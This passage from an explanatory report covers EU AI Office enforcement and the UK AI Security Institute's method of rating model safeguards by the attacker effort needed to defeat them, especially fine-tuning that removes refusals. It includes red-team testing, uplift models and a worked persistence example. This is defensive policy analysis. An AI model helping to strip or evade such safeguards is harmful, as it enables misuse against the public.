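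The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. Mondaq reports that one set of questions concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The answers could show how much providers know about what customers do with fine-tuned models.

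### Judging safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them

The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, has developed a method that suits fine-tuning attacks better than a compute threshold does. The method assesses how much effort a malicious person would need to defeat a developer's safeguards, and how needing that effort would affect the amount of misuse.

The institute recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. The developer should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Outside experts should produce or check some of that evidence. For fine-tuning, a suitable requirement might be that a person with ordinary programming skills and $1,000 can't obtain a capable model that answers harmful requests.

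The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how to use safeguard tests to inform a decision. Testers try to defeat the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort they needed. The developer then enters this result in an "uplift model", along with evidence about what the AI system can do and who might want to misuse it. The uplift model estimates how far the safeguards would discourage real misuse.

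A simplified example shows why effort matters more than the fee. Suppose half of all would-be attackers give up for every ten hours of work an attack requires. The share who continue after *h* hours is then:

*w* = ½^(*h*/10)

Suppose that every ten hours of work halves the number of people who would continue trying to remove a model's safeguards. At two hours of work, 87% would continue. If stricter checks raised the work to 42 hours, only about 5% would. Raising the fee from $7 to $67 might discourage hardly anyone. The halving rate is invented, and a real estimate would be very uncertain, since people who intend serious harm may be unusually persistent. But the calculation makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it.

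Most published cost studies don't report the total effort, including failed attempts, with all of the provider's checks switched on, and this method requires that figure. The institute's approach also involves evaluating a host's data screen, model tests and monitoring separately and then combining the results, because they are difficult to evaluate all at once.

Measurements of the effort needed to remove safeguards also go out of date. The AI Security Institute expects people to discover new ways around safeguards after release, and recommends continuing to gather evidence, for example through repeated testing or rewards for people who report weaknesses. If the estimated risk rises too far, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes who has access. A provider could apply the same procedure to a fine-tuning API by setting a minimum level of effort before launch and suspending new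 jobs if a later measurement falls below it.
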